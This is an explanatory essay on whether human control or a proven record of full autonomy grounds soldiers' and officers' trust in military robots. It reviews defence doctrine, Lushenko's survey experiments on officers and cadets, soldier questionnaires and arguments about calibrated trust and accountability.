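# Human control and proven full autonomy as grounds for trust in military robots

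## The claim and the terms it depends on

Military robots are machines that armed forces use on land, at sea and in the air for work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting for people, such as clearing bombs, carrying supplies, watching roads and, in some cases, shooting. Some are little more than remote-controlled vehicles. Others use software to steer themselves, search an area or pick out possible targets, and many do some of these jobs alone while a person does the rest. Armies that buy these robots care a good deal about whether their soldiers trust them, because soldiers may not use a robot they distrust and may be killed if they trust one too much.

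One answer to the question of what earns that trust has two parts:

- If a human being partly controls a military robot for most of the time, people trust it.
- If a military robot has shown reliable full autonomy during force development and training, people trust it.

The paired wording has no known author. It does not appear in the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) or *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022), or in the British Army's *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, though all three discuss trust.

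C stands for partial human control most of the time, R for a proven record of reliable full autonomy, and T for trust. The claim is C → T and R → T, which is the same as (C or R) → T. Either ground is enough for trust, and neither is necessary. Someone who states that people trust robots "on either of two grounds" may well mean the stronger claim that no other ground exists, written T → (C or R). A platoon that distrusts a robot with an excellent test record is a counterexample to R → T. A platoon that trusts an untested and unsupervised robot because the sergeant likes it is a counterexample only to the stronger claim.

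The arrows are best read as saying that human control, or a proven record, causes people to trust the robot more than they otherwise would, though with exceptions. Testing this requires a comparison, so a survey in which most soldiers trust supervised robots doesn't settle much unless the same soldiers are also asked about the same robot without supervision.

### One robot, four functions

An infantry company might use a tracked robot with a machine gun to guard a road at night. The robot has four functions: it drives, searches, identifies and fires. It follows its route, sweeps its cameras and marks shapes that its software classifies as armed people, all without help, but it cannot fire until a soldier with a tablet presses a button.

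A *robotic and autonomous system*, commonly abbreviated RAS, is a machine that acts in the physical world under remote control, under its own software, or under a mix of the two. Official papers use the abbreviation in different ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) uses it for "remote and automated systems", and the Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) also includes software agents that carry out cyber tasks and have no physical body.

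*Full autonomy* means that, after activation, the system carries out the whole of a stated task with no further human input. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the task. The robot on the road has full autonomy in driving but none in firing. The Australian Army warned in 2018 that calling a platform autonomous can mislead when only part of it is. Its 2022 strategy set a strict standard that requires every sub-system to be autonomous and an autonomous supervisor to control them all. A car with a parking assistant fails because a fully autonomous car would also have to decide when to park. To meet the same standard, the robot would have to decide for itself when to stop driving and start searching, and whether to shoot. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) instead uses the term "systems with autonomous capabilities", which avoids classifying a whole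 system as autonomous or not.

The UK Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for a machine that understands higher-level intent and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. It called a machine that follows predefined rules "automated". A gun that fires at anything warm that crosses a line is therefore fully autonomous in the plain sense but only automated in the British one. The Ministry also observed that some landmines would count as autonomous as the military uses the word informally. An army's announcement that it has demonstrated full autonomy means little unless the reader knows which definition the army used and for which task.

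With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take a particular action until a person approves it, as with the robot's gun. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The company could change the gun to this second arrangement by letting it fire five seconds after it marks a target, unless the soldier presses "stop". The gun would then fire if the soldier did nothing, whereas under the current arrangement it would not.

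These labels mean different things in different sources. In the 2017 article *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, Nahavandi uses "in the loop" for machines that work for a period and then stop, which fits the definition above. The Australian Army's 2022 scale uses the same phrase for a person who monitors and intervenes, and describes the most autonomous machines as ones for which the "human starts the loop".

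*Variable autonomy* is a design in which people can raise or lower how much the system does by itself during a mission. A soldier might take over the steering of a robotic vehicle in a village and let it steer itself again on the open road.

### Trust, and what trust is about

*Trust* is a person's expectation that a system will do its task when the outcome is uncertain and failure would harm that person or their mission. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, an issue brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly defines it as confidence in the reliability of the system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. The first definition includes harm because a soldier who sleeps while the robot keeps guard is trusting it with much more than one who expects it to cross an empty car park.

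*Trustworthiness* is the system's actual fitness to be relied on for a stated task in stated conditions, whatever anyone believes about it. *Reliance* is what a person does: letting the system act instead of acting or checking. All three can come apart. Soldiers can rely on a robot they distrust because they have orders to, and can distrust one that works well. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes US Army crews who took real armed robots through live-fire gunnery and training exercises. The teams often reached qualifying scores. Yet crew members reported relatively low to moderate trust, and they did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. (The scores belong to the humans and machines together, so they don't establish how good the automation was.)

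*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the task at hand. If the robot identifies armed people much better by day than by night, a soldier with calibrated trust checks its identifications more often after dark. Militaries now treat calibrated trust as the goal. The British Army wrote that trust must be "optimised rather than simply maximised", because operators with too much trust depend on systems they may not understand, while commanders with too little hold capable machines back. In 2023 the US Defense Department started a centre for measuring calibrated trust. As part of that effort, Short, Cady and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that they collected trust measures on AI-enabled weapons from more than 80 soldiers.

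The two-part claim does not address calibration, or how well soldiers' trust matches a robot's reliability. It would still be true if soldiers trusted bad robots as much as good ones whenever a person held the controls. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one way this can happen. For example, a soldier presses the button every time the robot marks a shape and, after a few quiet nights, no longer looks at the picture.

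The remaining terms concern proof. *Assurance* is evidence and argument, open to review, that a system will behave acceptably within stated limits. In an "assurance case", as described by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, engineers must argue from explicit evidence that the system is likely enough to do what it should and avoid what it should not, given how it is meant to work with people. The limits, called the system's *operating envelope*, are the places, conditions, targets and tasks for which it has been tested and approved. For example, a robot that has passed trials only on dry roads in open country has no test record for a flooded town.

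*Force development* is the work of designing, trying out and equipping a future force, and it includes experiments and war games. It overlaps with training, but in the British Army's terminology, experiments are mainly meant to generate evidence for force development, while training mainly produces people who can do the job.

### The nearest official statement

The closest relative of the claim in official writing is a section called "Trust, assurance and legislation" in *Human-Machine Teaming*, also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in May 2018 to guide force development and policy. The Ministry expected forces to adopt robots in significantly larger numbers as these become more cost-effective and "develop a reliable track record". It then listed four factors that affect trust in a system:

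- *Mechanical understanding.* The better people understand how a system works, the more comfortable they tend to be with it.
- *Predictability.* People gain confidence when they can consistently anticipate what the system will do. For AI this includes how well it tolerates faults and bad data.
- *Familiarity.* Trust is emotional as well as intellectual, and grows as people use the thing, or see it working, more often.
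- *Context.* Trust depends on where and how people use the system, much as drivers take more care on an icy road.

The Ministry cited no study for the list, which is best read as professional judgement. The remark about a track record also gives the claim only limited support. It concerns adoption by armed forces, which is reliance by institutions, and it makes adoption depend on cost as well as reliability. It doesn't require full autonomy either, since a remote-controlled robot can build a good track record.

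Still, the four factors help to explain how a proven record might produce trust. A long run of successful trials makes a robot more predictable to anyone who knows the results, and more familiar to anyone who was there. The trials don't improve mechanical understanding, and context reduces their value whenever the war differs from the test range. Under the British definition of an autonomous system, there is also the difficulty that the machine's overall activity will be predictable but its individual actions may not be. That may satisfy a planner who wants the road guarded until morning, but a soldier lying ten metres from the gun is concerned with its individual actions.

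Human control is not among the four factors. The Ministry of Defence did want operators to be able to vary their control from moment to moment, but mainly for reasons of attention and speed. People can leave low-risk work to the machines, with alarms to call them back, and concentrate on ambiguous problems. Where the Ministry linked trust and control, it treated trust as affecting control rather than resulting from it: the more people trust the AI, the less digital connection they will demand in order to keep control of it. The British Army likewise described soldiers first controlling machines, then tasking them and finally only supervising them, ceding more control as technology and trust grow.

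In British doctrine, trust leads to less control, while the claim is that control leads to more trust. Both could be true. If so, armies will most closely control the robots they trust least, and a simple count from service records would link close control with low trust even if control had raised trust in every case. Only a comparison of different levels of control over the same robot doing the same task would show whether control raises trust.

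### "Most of the time" and "shown"

Suppose the robot guards its road for ten hours and the soldier spends two minutes deciding whether it may fire. The soldier controlled the robot for about 0.3 per cent of the time, and controlled one of its four functions. In ordinary speech, though, a human controlled the gun, which is what most people would want to know.

In the reverse arrangement, the soldier steers, points the cameras and confirms every identification all night, but the machine alone determines when to fire. A human is then in control for nearly all of the hours and performs three of the four functions, yet few people would find this reassuring.

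A third reading of "most of the time" is "except in emergencies", meaning that a person runs the robot unless the radio link fails or an attack comes too fast for a human to respond. Neither is rare in war. The Australian Army wanted users to be able to trust machines when the network is gone and there are no back-up human controls, whether the machine carries on or shuts itself down. Emergencies are also when an armed robot is most likely to shoot, so promising human control only at other times leaves out much of what people worry about. The claim as worded measures control by time, but the most charitable version would weigh it by consequence and give the most weight to who decides on the use of force.

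"Control" is ambiguous too, because a person can have it formally without exercising it. The UK Ministry of Defence reported trials from 2016 in which operators could manage up to four or five systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. Operators could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one aircraft through difficult terrain under threat took all of an operator's attention and left the other machines unwatched. A soldier formally in control of five robots may therefore be controlling only one of them.

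The phrase "shown reliable full autonomy" leaves unclear what should happen once a robot has proved reliable. It may mean that the force then lets the robot fight with no further human input. Or it may mean only that soldiers are more confident in the robot because it has proved that it could work alone, while a person still supervises it. Someone could accept the second arrangement but strongly object to the first.

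It also matters which task the robot performed and who saw it. A thousand faultless night drives are evidence only about its driving. The engineers and experimenters who work in force development see different events from the soldiers who later train with the robot. The Ministry of Defence counted on challenging joint training of people and machines to build "collective trust and confidence". Soldiers can find a reason to trust a robot in a test report, but they can't become familiar with it that way.

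### Four combinations

Crossing the two grounds gives four cases. The table takes control and autonomy in the function that matters most, firing.

| Human control most of the time | Reliable full autonomy proven | The robot on the road | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A soldier approves each shot; the gun has also passed trials in which it fired by itself | Trust, on both grounds |
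| Yes | No | A soldier approves each shot; nobody has shown that the gun can be left to itself | Trust, on control alone |
| No | Yes | The gun fires by itself, within the envelope of its trials | Trust, on the record alone |
| No | No | The gun fires by itself and has no record | Nothing, if the two grounds are merely sufficient; no trust, if they are the only ones |

The claim is best tested on robots that have either human control or a proven record of full autonomy, but not both. If a robot has both, soldiers' trust in it could come from either. If a robot is under human control but has no record, the claim predicts that soldiers will trust it even though nobody has established that it is trustworthy. That trust is desirable only if the operator can make up for the robot's faults. A more basic question is whether soldiers in this case trust the robot, or trust its operator and so don't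 need to trust the robot.

When a robot has a proven record but no human control, the claim's prediction depends on how one reads "shown". If a proven record is enough to justify trust, the claim is boldest in this case. If the record only adds confidence in a machine that somebody still supervises, the claim makes no prediction about an unsupervised robot, and a person who holds it can refuse to stand near one without contradicting it.

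If the claim is read causally, the baseline for the other three cases is a robot with neither human control nor a proven record. No responsible army would put such a robot on a real road with live ammunition, so researchers have to make the comparison using simulators or written scenarios in which people state what they would do. With either method, respondents face no consequences if their answers are wrong.

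### Whose trust

"People trust it" doesn't specify which people. IDA points out that the right evidence and argument depend on whose trust matters, and that careless use of the word "trust" hides this. At least four groups are involved with the robot on the road.

The operator is the soldier with the tablet, who controls the robot directly and knows its habits. The troops nearby have neither that control nor that knowledge. When a human controls the gun, they depend on someone they may not be able to see, who may be tired or busy with another machine, so the control that reassures the operator is only indirect for them. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reported that front-line personnel are more apprehensive about robots than their commanders are. The survey behind the article questioned 800 Australian officer cadets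 and midshipmen, who were still training to lead, so it is weak evidence of a difference between ranks.

The British Army holds that commanders remain wholly accountable for what robots do, so they have reason to want proof that an operator might not ask for. A company commander may never handle the robot and will know it through reports, test results and what subordinates say. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper from a London defence institute, argues that good test results are not enough by themselves, because trust in military AI also depends on organisation, command structures, culture and leadership.

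Another group that might trust the robot is the public, along with the governments that act for it and write rules such as US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Most citizens will never see the robot or read its test reports, so the British Army described a chain in which soldiers trust machines, military regulators trust soldiers, and society trusts the regulators. In that chain, only the soldiers trust the robot itself. A citizen who knows nothing about an armed robot's controls or record could still be content with it only because the regulators have a good reputation, which is a ground for trust that the claim does not mention.

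## Why service members say they prefer human control

When researchers ask officers and soldiers about armed robots, the answers on average favour keeping a person involved. The reasoning behind this preference goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who can intervene limits the damage when a robot fails.
2. A person can judge context that the robot misses.
3. If something goes wrong, there is someone to hold accountable.
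4. Therefore people will trust the robot more when a person has some control over it.

The fact that an operator can intervene, use judgment and be held accountable doesn't by itself show that human control makes people trust a robot more. Intervention and judgment affect how well the person and the robot perform together, and so how trustworthy they are, while accountability concerns who can be blamed. Trust depends on what people believe about these things. A soldier who wrongly thinks the operator can always stop the robot in time may trust it more, while a soldier who has never heard of the stop button has no reason to. The argument must therefore also assume that people believe its three premises and that these beliefs affect their trust. Whether the premises are true bears on whether the trust is deserved, but only evidence about attitudes and conduct can show whether it exists.

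### Stopping a failure

If the robot guarding the road at night starts to drive towards a ditch, the soldier with the tablet has several seconds to notice and press "stop" before any damage is done. But if the gun fires by itself at a farmer, the farmer has been hit by the time the soldier understands the mistake, and the stop button can only prevent further shots. Requiring approval before each shot works better here because it can prevent the first one. Neither the stop button nor the approval requirement helps much if the robot fails to detect an attacker, since nothing on the tablet prompts the soldier to act.

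So the first premise holds when a person can see the failure, has time to correct it and has a working radio link to the robot. War makes all three conditions harder to meet. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes human approval that becomes nominal once there are more targets than any operator can review. It also reports that close control succeeded in late 2025, when Ukrainian armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people operated them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. Those operators did much more than stand by to correct a machine, though, so the episode provides little evidence about the value of being able to intervene in software's decisions.

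### Judging what the machine misses

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues from experience for human judgment. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that he trusted his men and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

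Ramos nonetheless wants a person to keep the decision to kill. He argues that software compares pixels with patterns it has learned, whereas soldiers infer intent from behaviour and surroundings. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he thinks close combat on the ground is a fundamentally different problem that more data and computing power won't solve.

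The firefight is an awkward example for this argument because the human judgment in it failed. Ramos admits this and adds that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. His story supports giving commanders better information, but it doesn't show that a machine would have decided worse that day. His claim that software can't supply judgment at all therefore depends on his general argument about what computers do.

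Ramos was on the mountain and could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices, but the soldier with the tablet may see only what the robot's cameras show. If the robot has mistaken a broom for a rifle because the picture is poor, the soldier has to judge from the same picture. The second premise is therefore strongest when the person has a source of information that the robot lacks.

CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, collected cases of human error in identifying targets. In one, a helicopter crew took aim at a convoy carrying women and children, thinking it was preventing an attack. Friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA concluded that requiring a human in the loop for the decision to fire would not eliminate the risks to civilians. It found that moving some decisions earlier, so that operators had fewer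 to make under pressure, was more successful. The international force in Afghanistan began changing its procedures in this way in 2009.

Human control exercised in advance would barely count towards who controls the robot "most of the time". A planner might spend an hour deciding that the gun must not fire towards a village, then play no part while the robot operates. The planner has still exercised human judgment, possibly better judgment than a tired soldier will manage at three in the morning.

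None of this shows that machines judge better than people. The premise depends on how a machine alone compares with a machine and a person together. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the more capable of the two would have done alone. A person can correct the machine's errors but can also overrule it when it is right.

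### Someone to answer for it

After the shooting, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. No robot can take responsibility like this. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the transcript of a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, the philosopher Rob Sparrow points out that computers won't feel regret, won't stand trial for war crimes and can't explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

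But removing human control doesn't by itself remove accountability. In the British Army, a commander would still answer for a gun that fires by itself. Removing control does affect whether it would be fair to blame the commander, since blame would hardly be fair if the commander had no way to foresee what the gun would do.

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point have worked on what a commander would need to be fairly held responsible. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a news item from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes training software built around four parts of moral agency: understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. Understanding includes knowing the weapon's capabilities and limitations. A commander learns these largely from the weapon's record, so the accountability premise also lends some support to trust based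 on proven autonomy.

It's also unclear why accountability should make anyone expect the robot to work. Knowing whom the army will punish afterwards does little to protect a soldier near the gun. The best explanation is that people who will have to answer for a mistake take more care to avoid one. Some officers seem to weigh accountability against performance. One officer Lushenko surveyed wanted precision above 95 per cent from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable", which suggests that this officer would accept such a system if it were precise enough.

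### An experiment with senior officers

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, tested the argument's conclusion directly. In October 2023 he surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, whose students are the pool from which the US military will draw its generals and admirals. He reports nearly 100 usable responses in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

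The officers read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of comparable strength. They then read a description of the technology that varied in nine respects:

- the platform (ground, air or space);
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence;
- its precision;
- its degree of autonomy;
- the number of civilians killed;
- the number of friendly soldiers saved;
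- its contribution to the mission;
- who regulated it;
- which other country had adopted it.

Each officer rated their trust in the technology for nine descriptions, on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). This produced over 800 observations.

This design is called a conjoint experiment. A computer chose the level of each attribute at random, so an officer might read about a precise, fully autonomous system for strikes and then about an imprecise, supervised one for relaying messages. Randomizing the attributes isolates the effect of each one. If every fully autonomous system in the survey had also been imprecise, low trust in those systems could have come from either the autonomy or the imprecision. With random combinations, precise systems are about as common among the autonomous descriptions as among the supervised ones, and the same goes for the other attributes. Any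 difference in average trust between autonomous and supervised systems must then come from autonomy or chance.

A level's marginal mean is the average rating of all descriptions that share that level, whatever else they contain. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, with .5 as the midpoint between trust and distrust. The last column shows his means converted back to the scale the officers used.

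| Feature of the described system | Mean trust (0–1) | 95% confidence interval | On the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | .59 | .56–.62 | 3.4 |
| Mixed control by human and machine | .68 | .65–.71 | 3.7 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | .56–.63 | 3.4 |
| Substantial precision | .62 | .59–.65 | 3.5 |
| Maximum precision | .70 | .67–.73 | 3.8 |
| Used to protect forces | .66 | .62–.69 | 3.6 |
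| Used to collect intelligence | .68 | .64–.72 | 3.7 |
| US regulation | .66 | .63–.69 | 3.6 |
| International regulation | .67 | .64–.70 | 3.7 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | .47 | .43–.50 | 2.9 |

Lushenko also estimated that using the systems for intelligence rather than strikes raised trust by .07, and that international regulation raised it by .09 compared with no regulation. Subtracting each effect gives trust levels of about .61 for strikes and about .58 for unregulated systems.

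The officers' stated trust was .09 higher for mixed control than for full autonomy, or a little over a third of a point on the five-point scale. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so it is experimental evidence that human control raises stated trust, though the effect is modest. Even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint, so on average the officers leaned slightly towards trusting them.

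More control didn't always bring more trust. The officers rated systems under manual control lower than systems under mixed control, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits the original claim, in which a human controls the robot only in part, but it counts against the argument that trust comes only from being able to intervene, judge and take responsibility. If that were true, full manual control should have scored highest. Perhaps the officers saw little point in an AI system that a person has to operate throughout.

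The consequences of using a system affected trust much more than who controlled it. Moving from the lowest to the highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by .31, over three times the effect of moving from mixed control to full autonomy, and brought average trust below the midpoint. People who want human control because they think it prevents civilian deaths might accept less of it if convinced that it doesn't.

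The experiment was mainly about military AI in general, so how far its results apply to robots depends on what the officers imagined. In the 2026 paper, Lushenko presents the results as being about AI for strategic decisions, while his article for the Modern War Institute presents them as being about teams of people and machines on the battlefield. The scenario, in which army forces adopt a technology that might carry out strikes, seems closer to the battlefield. But an officer who read that the technology was "space-based" and a "communication relay" was not picturing an armed robot on the ground.

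### Stated precision and witnessed reliability

Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, and going from mixed control to full autonomy lowered it by .09. If these effects simply add up, the officers would have trusted a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as one with mixed control and moderate precision.

The effects of control and performance on trust probably don't simply add together when a system is used to kill. Lushenko estimated that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by .12, more than maximum precision increased it. Officers seem to accept performance as a substitute for control more readily when a system is used for surveillance than for strikes.

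The experiment tested the effect of stated precision, which is different from the effect of a proven record. Officers in the experiment read that a system has maximum precision and have no reason to doubt it. Soldiers in the field never get that assurance. They have a manufacturer's figure, perhaps a report of trials on different ground, and whatever they have seen the robot do. Even if they have watched it identify twenty shapes without a mistake, they can't be sure that it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy would get twenty in a row right about one time in eight, assuming that its errors are independent.

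Precision, which in this survey meant rarely misidentifying targets, is also only part of reliability. A precise robot can still throw a track, lose its radio link or run out of battery. Seeing a robot make mistakes may also affect people differently from reading its error rate. Lushenko cites research showing that high initial trust in AI declines as users see it underperform. His experiment couldn't test this because participants never saw a system operate. The .11 measures how much officers value accuracy when they take it as given, not how much trust a year of successful training would produce.

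### Supporting what they don't trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline description that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight.

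For strategic decisions, trust was again higher under human oversight than under machine oversight, but it was still 10.5 per cent below the baseline, compared with 18.8 per cent below for machine oversight. The baseline group was told nothing about oversight. Its officers may have imagined something less alarming than AI helping to set strategy, or may have assumed that a person would be in charge.

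Of the four cases, tactical decisions under machine oversight come closest to an armed robot acting alone. Officers' support for adopting systems of this kind was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and they supported them significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. In the podcast he blames military leaders' message that these technologies are decisive and that the force must use them to stay ahead of its enemies.

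Surveys of trust may not predict what armies will do, because an officer can prefer human control, distrust a robot without it and still vote to buy the robot.

### Cadets who accept lower accuracy

In November 2023 Lushenko extended his nine-attribute experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future US officers at universities, and collected over 4,000 observations. According to his Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission's success.

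This could be a sensible trade, since a commander may reasonably accept some mistakes from a machine that wins the battle. It's still worrying for calibrated trust, because the "less accurate" systems in the experiment were more likely to misidentify a target, and the people at risk from such errors are often not the people who benefit from the success.

The difference between cadets and senior officers also has more than one possible cause. The cadets are younger, but they have also had less military education and probably little or no combat experience. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, discusses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In the podcast, Lushenko says that their research shows cadets can be trained to trust AI that directs soldiers in battle, and Sparrow warns against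 deferring to people merely because they grew up with digital technology. People who are used to a technology may have stopped noticing its flaws.

Government Executive reported apprehension about robots based on a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, which asked about deploying alongside fully autonomous weapons. Australian cadets have also been open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. These attitudes are compatible, since a cadet might welcome a robot that carries ammunition but refuse to patrol next to one that picks its own targets. But Lushenko objects that the existing studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were more descriptive than experimental. Because the researchers didn't vary one feature of the robot while holding the others constant, the studies can't show how much of the unease came from the lack of human control. It might have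 come from doubts about whether the robot would work.

### Human pilots, different trust

Older research compares drones with crewed aircraft, both of which are under human control. In a 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked why troops don't trust drones. Their respondents included joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who help to direct air support from the ground. According to the Modern War Institute article's summary, the respondents' preferences varied with the danger of the operation, and they trusted crewed aircraft over uncrewed ones when ground forces were under fire.

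A Reaper drone can fly itself on autopilot, but a human crew makes its targeting decisions, as a pilot does in a crewed aircraft. If ground controllers cared only about having a person decide whether to fire, they should have had no preference between the two.

Something else about the crewed aircraft must have reassured them. They may have thought that a pilot overhead sees more, reacts faster or feels more urgency than a crew at a distant base. They may have been wrong, since drone operators, who know first-hand what their aircraft can do, disputed the findings.

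The drone case shows that controllers can still distrust an aircraft a great deal when a human controls it. It doesn't refute the claim that human control raises trust, because it includes no aircraft without human control, and these controllers might have trusted an autonomous drone even less. If an army advertises a robot as "human-controlled", soldiers may still want to know who the human is, where that person is sitting and what he or she can see.

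### What soldiers ask engineers for

The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, asked soldiers more practical questions. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 130 soldiers, mostly American, who answered questionnaires at exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. The largest questionnaire, with 140 responses, was about battlefield robots in general. Another asked 88 respondents for written opinions on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

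Soldiers' opinions on lethal AI weapons ranged from refusing ever to use them to fully accepting the AI's decisions on identifying, targeting and engaging. Some fell in between and would accept such a weapon only with human oversight, human permission or a human pulling the trigger. Like Lushenko's officers, the soldiers were more comfortable with AI for tasks such as surveillance and detecting targets. They expected robots to make units more effective but didn't regard them as teammates. Some also indicated that they would need to stay close to an AI system and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working, which would use up some of the attention the robot was supposed to save.

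The soldiers wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon at every stage leading up to an attack, and above all to have an emergency stop. But control doesn't seem to have been their most common concern. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a presentation of the same research, reports that soldiers most often asked for a reliable, easy-to-use weapon that doesn't slow the unit down. One piece of advice to the engineers was to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers also wanted control over the weapon's lethality, as long as that control wasn't burdensome. They liked joysticks and distrusted voice commands because battles are chaotic.

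These wishes conflict. On a quiet night, the soldier with the tablet can easily approve each shot. If attackers come from three directions, each approval takes time the soldier doesn't have, and control becomes the burden that respondents wanted to avoid. A soldier who sincerely tells a researcher that a human must approve every shot may want a different setting an hour into an attack.

The soldiers also wanted evidence of performance. Decision-makers in particular asked for direct experience with the weapon in many adverse situations. Next, they most valued the word of soldiers who had that experience, and they also wanted test results from disinterested outsiders. Respondents asked for success and failure rates from similar missions. These soldiers wanted both human control and a good record, which the original claim presents as alternatives.

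In written answers, service members wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. Two smaller questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, asked how much confidence an AI should have to report before a soldier acted on it, and the average answers were between 70 and 80 per cent. The questions covered several stages of an attack, and acting on a doubtful report may mean taking a closer look, so the lower figures are less reckless than they sound. Both samples are too small for the averages to be of much use as design standards.

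### Answers without robots

Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were too hard to read and didn't separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems clearly enough. The second flaw is serious for anyone studying whether human control affects trust, because two soldiers who gave opposite answers may have been imagining different weapons. The researchers want future surveys to ask about specific functions of specific weapons after soldiers have used them or at least seen a demonstration, so that the answers depend less on "abstract theoretical speculations".

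Lushenko's experiments describe the systems more exactly, but they too rely on descriptions rather than real machines. His respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach rather than a random selection from the armed forces. Randomly assigning the descriptions makes the comparison between levels of autonomy fair for these officers, but most were between 36 and 55 years old and had decades of service, so they don't resemble a typical infantry platoon. Lushenko notes that a survey also leaves out the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. He points to a 2025 study that found broadly similar considerations behind the attitudes of senior British officers. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to two American colleges, but it doesn't show whether junior ranks think the same way.

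Officers may also have given the answer their profession expects. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and officers who have spent years learning such rules could endorse human control out of habit. The study reduces this problem somewhat by varying nine attributes at once, which makes it harder for officers to tell which one the researcher cares about.

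A more recent study at West Point measured what people did as well as what they said. The 236 cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Defense One (2026) reports that they were less than half as likely as members of the public to make an automation-bias error by accepting mistaken advice. They also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, so education may have helped, though people who enter a military academy could differ from civilians in other ways. The result gives some support to the idea that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. But the cadets were working at a screen, knew they had a decision to make, had time to make it, and were not under fire.

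## Whether control produces trust or takes its place

The officers in Lushenko's study gave higher trust ratings to systems that a person and a machine control together than to systems that act alone. But people often want controls over something because they don't trust it, so the ratings don't by themselves show that control produces trust. A driving instructor, for example, will let a beginner drive through town if the car has a second brake pedal. The instructor agrees to get in because of the pedal, but it would be odd to say that the pedal makes the instructor trust the beginner.

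If military robots are like this, human control takes the place of trust rather than producing it, so the claim's first ground is mistaken. Soldiers who keep the controls can use a robot without having to trust it.

### The definition behind the objection

The objection draws on a definition widely used in research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important. This willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

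They give the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee sees little risk, so he isn't making himself vulnerable, though an observer might mistake his cooperation for trust. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about predictability. If someone behaves well only because of strong controls, others may refuse to be vulnerable to that person once the controls are gone.

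The soldier with the tablet is in much the same position as the employee. As long as the gun can't fire without approval, a wrong decision by the software to fire does no harm unless the soldier agrees with it. So the soldier can use the robot every night without being willing to let it decide when to shoot.

A soldier who controls a robot may still trust it. One soldier may approve each shot only because the rules require it, and would be willing to let the gun fire by itself, while another may approve each shot because the software seems dangerous. The definition allows for both soldiers, so it establishes that control makes trust unnecessary and that we can't tell whether soldiers trust the gun from the fact that they approve its shots.

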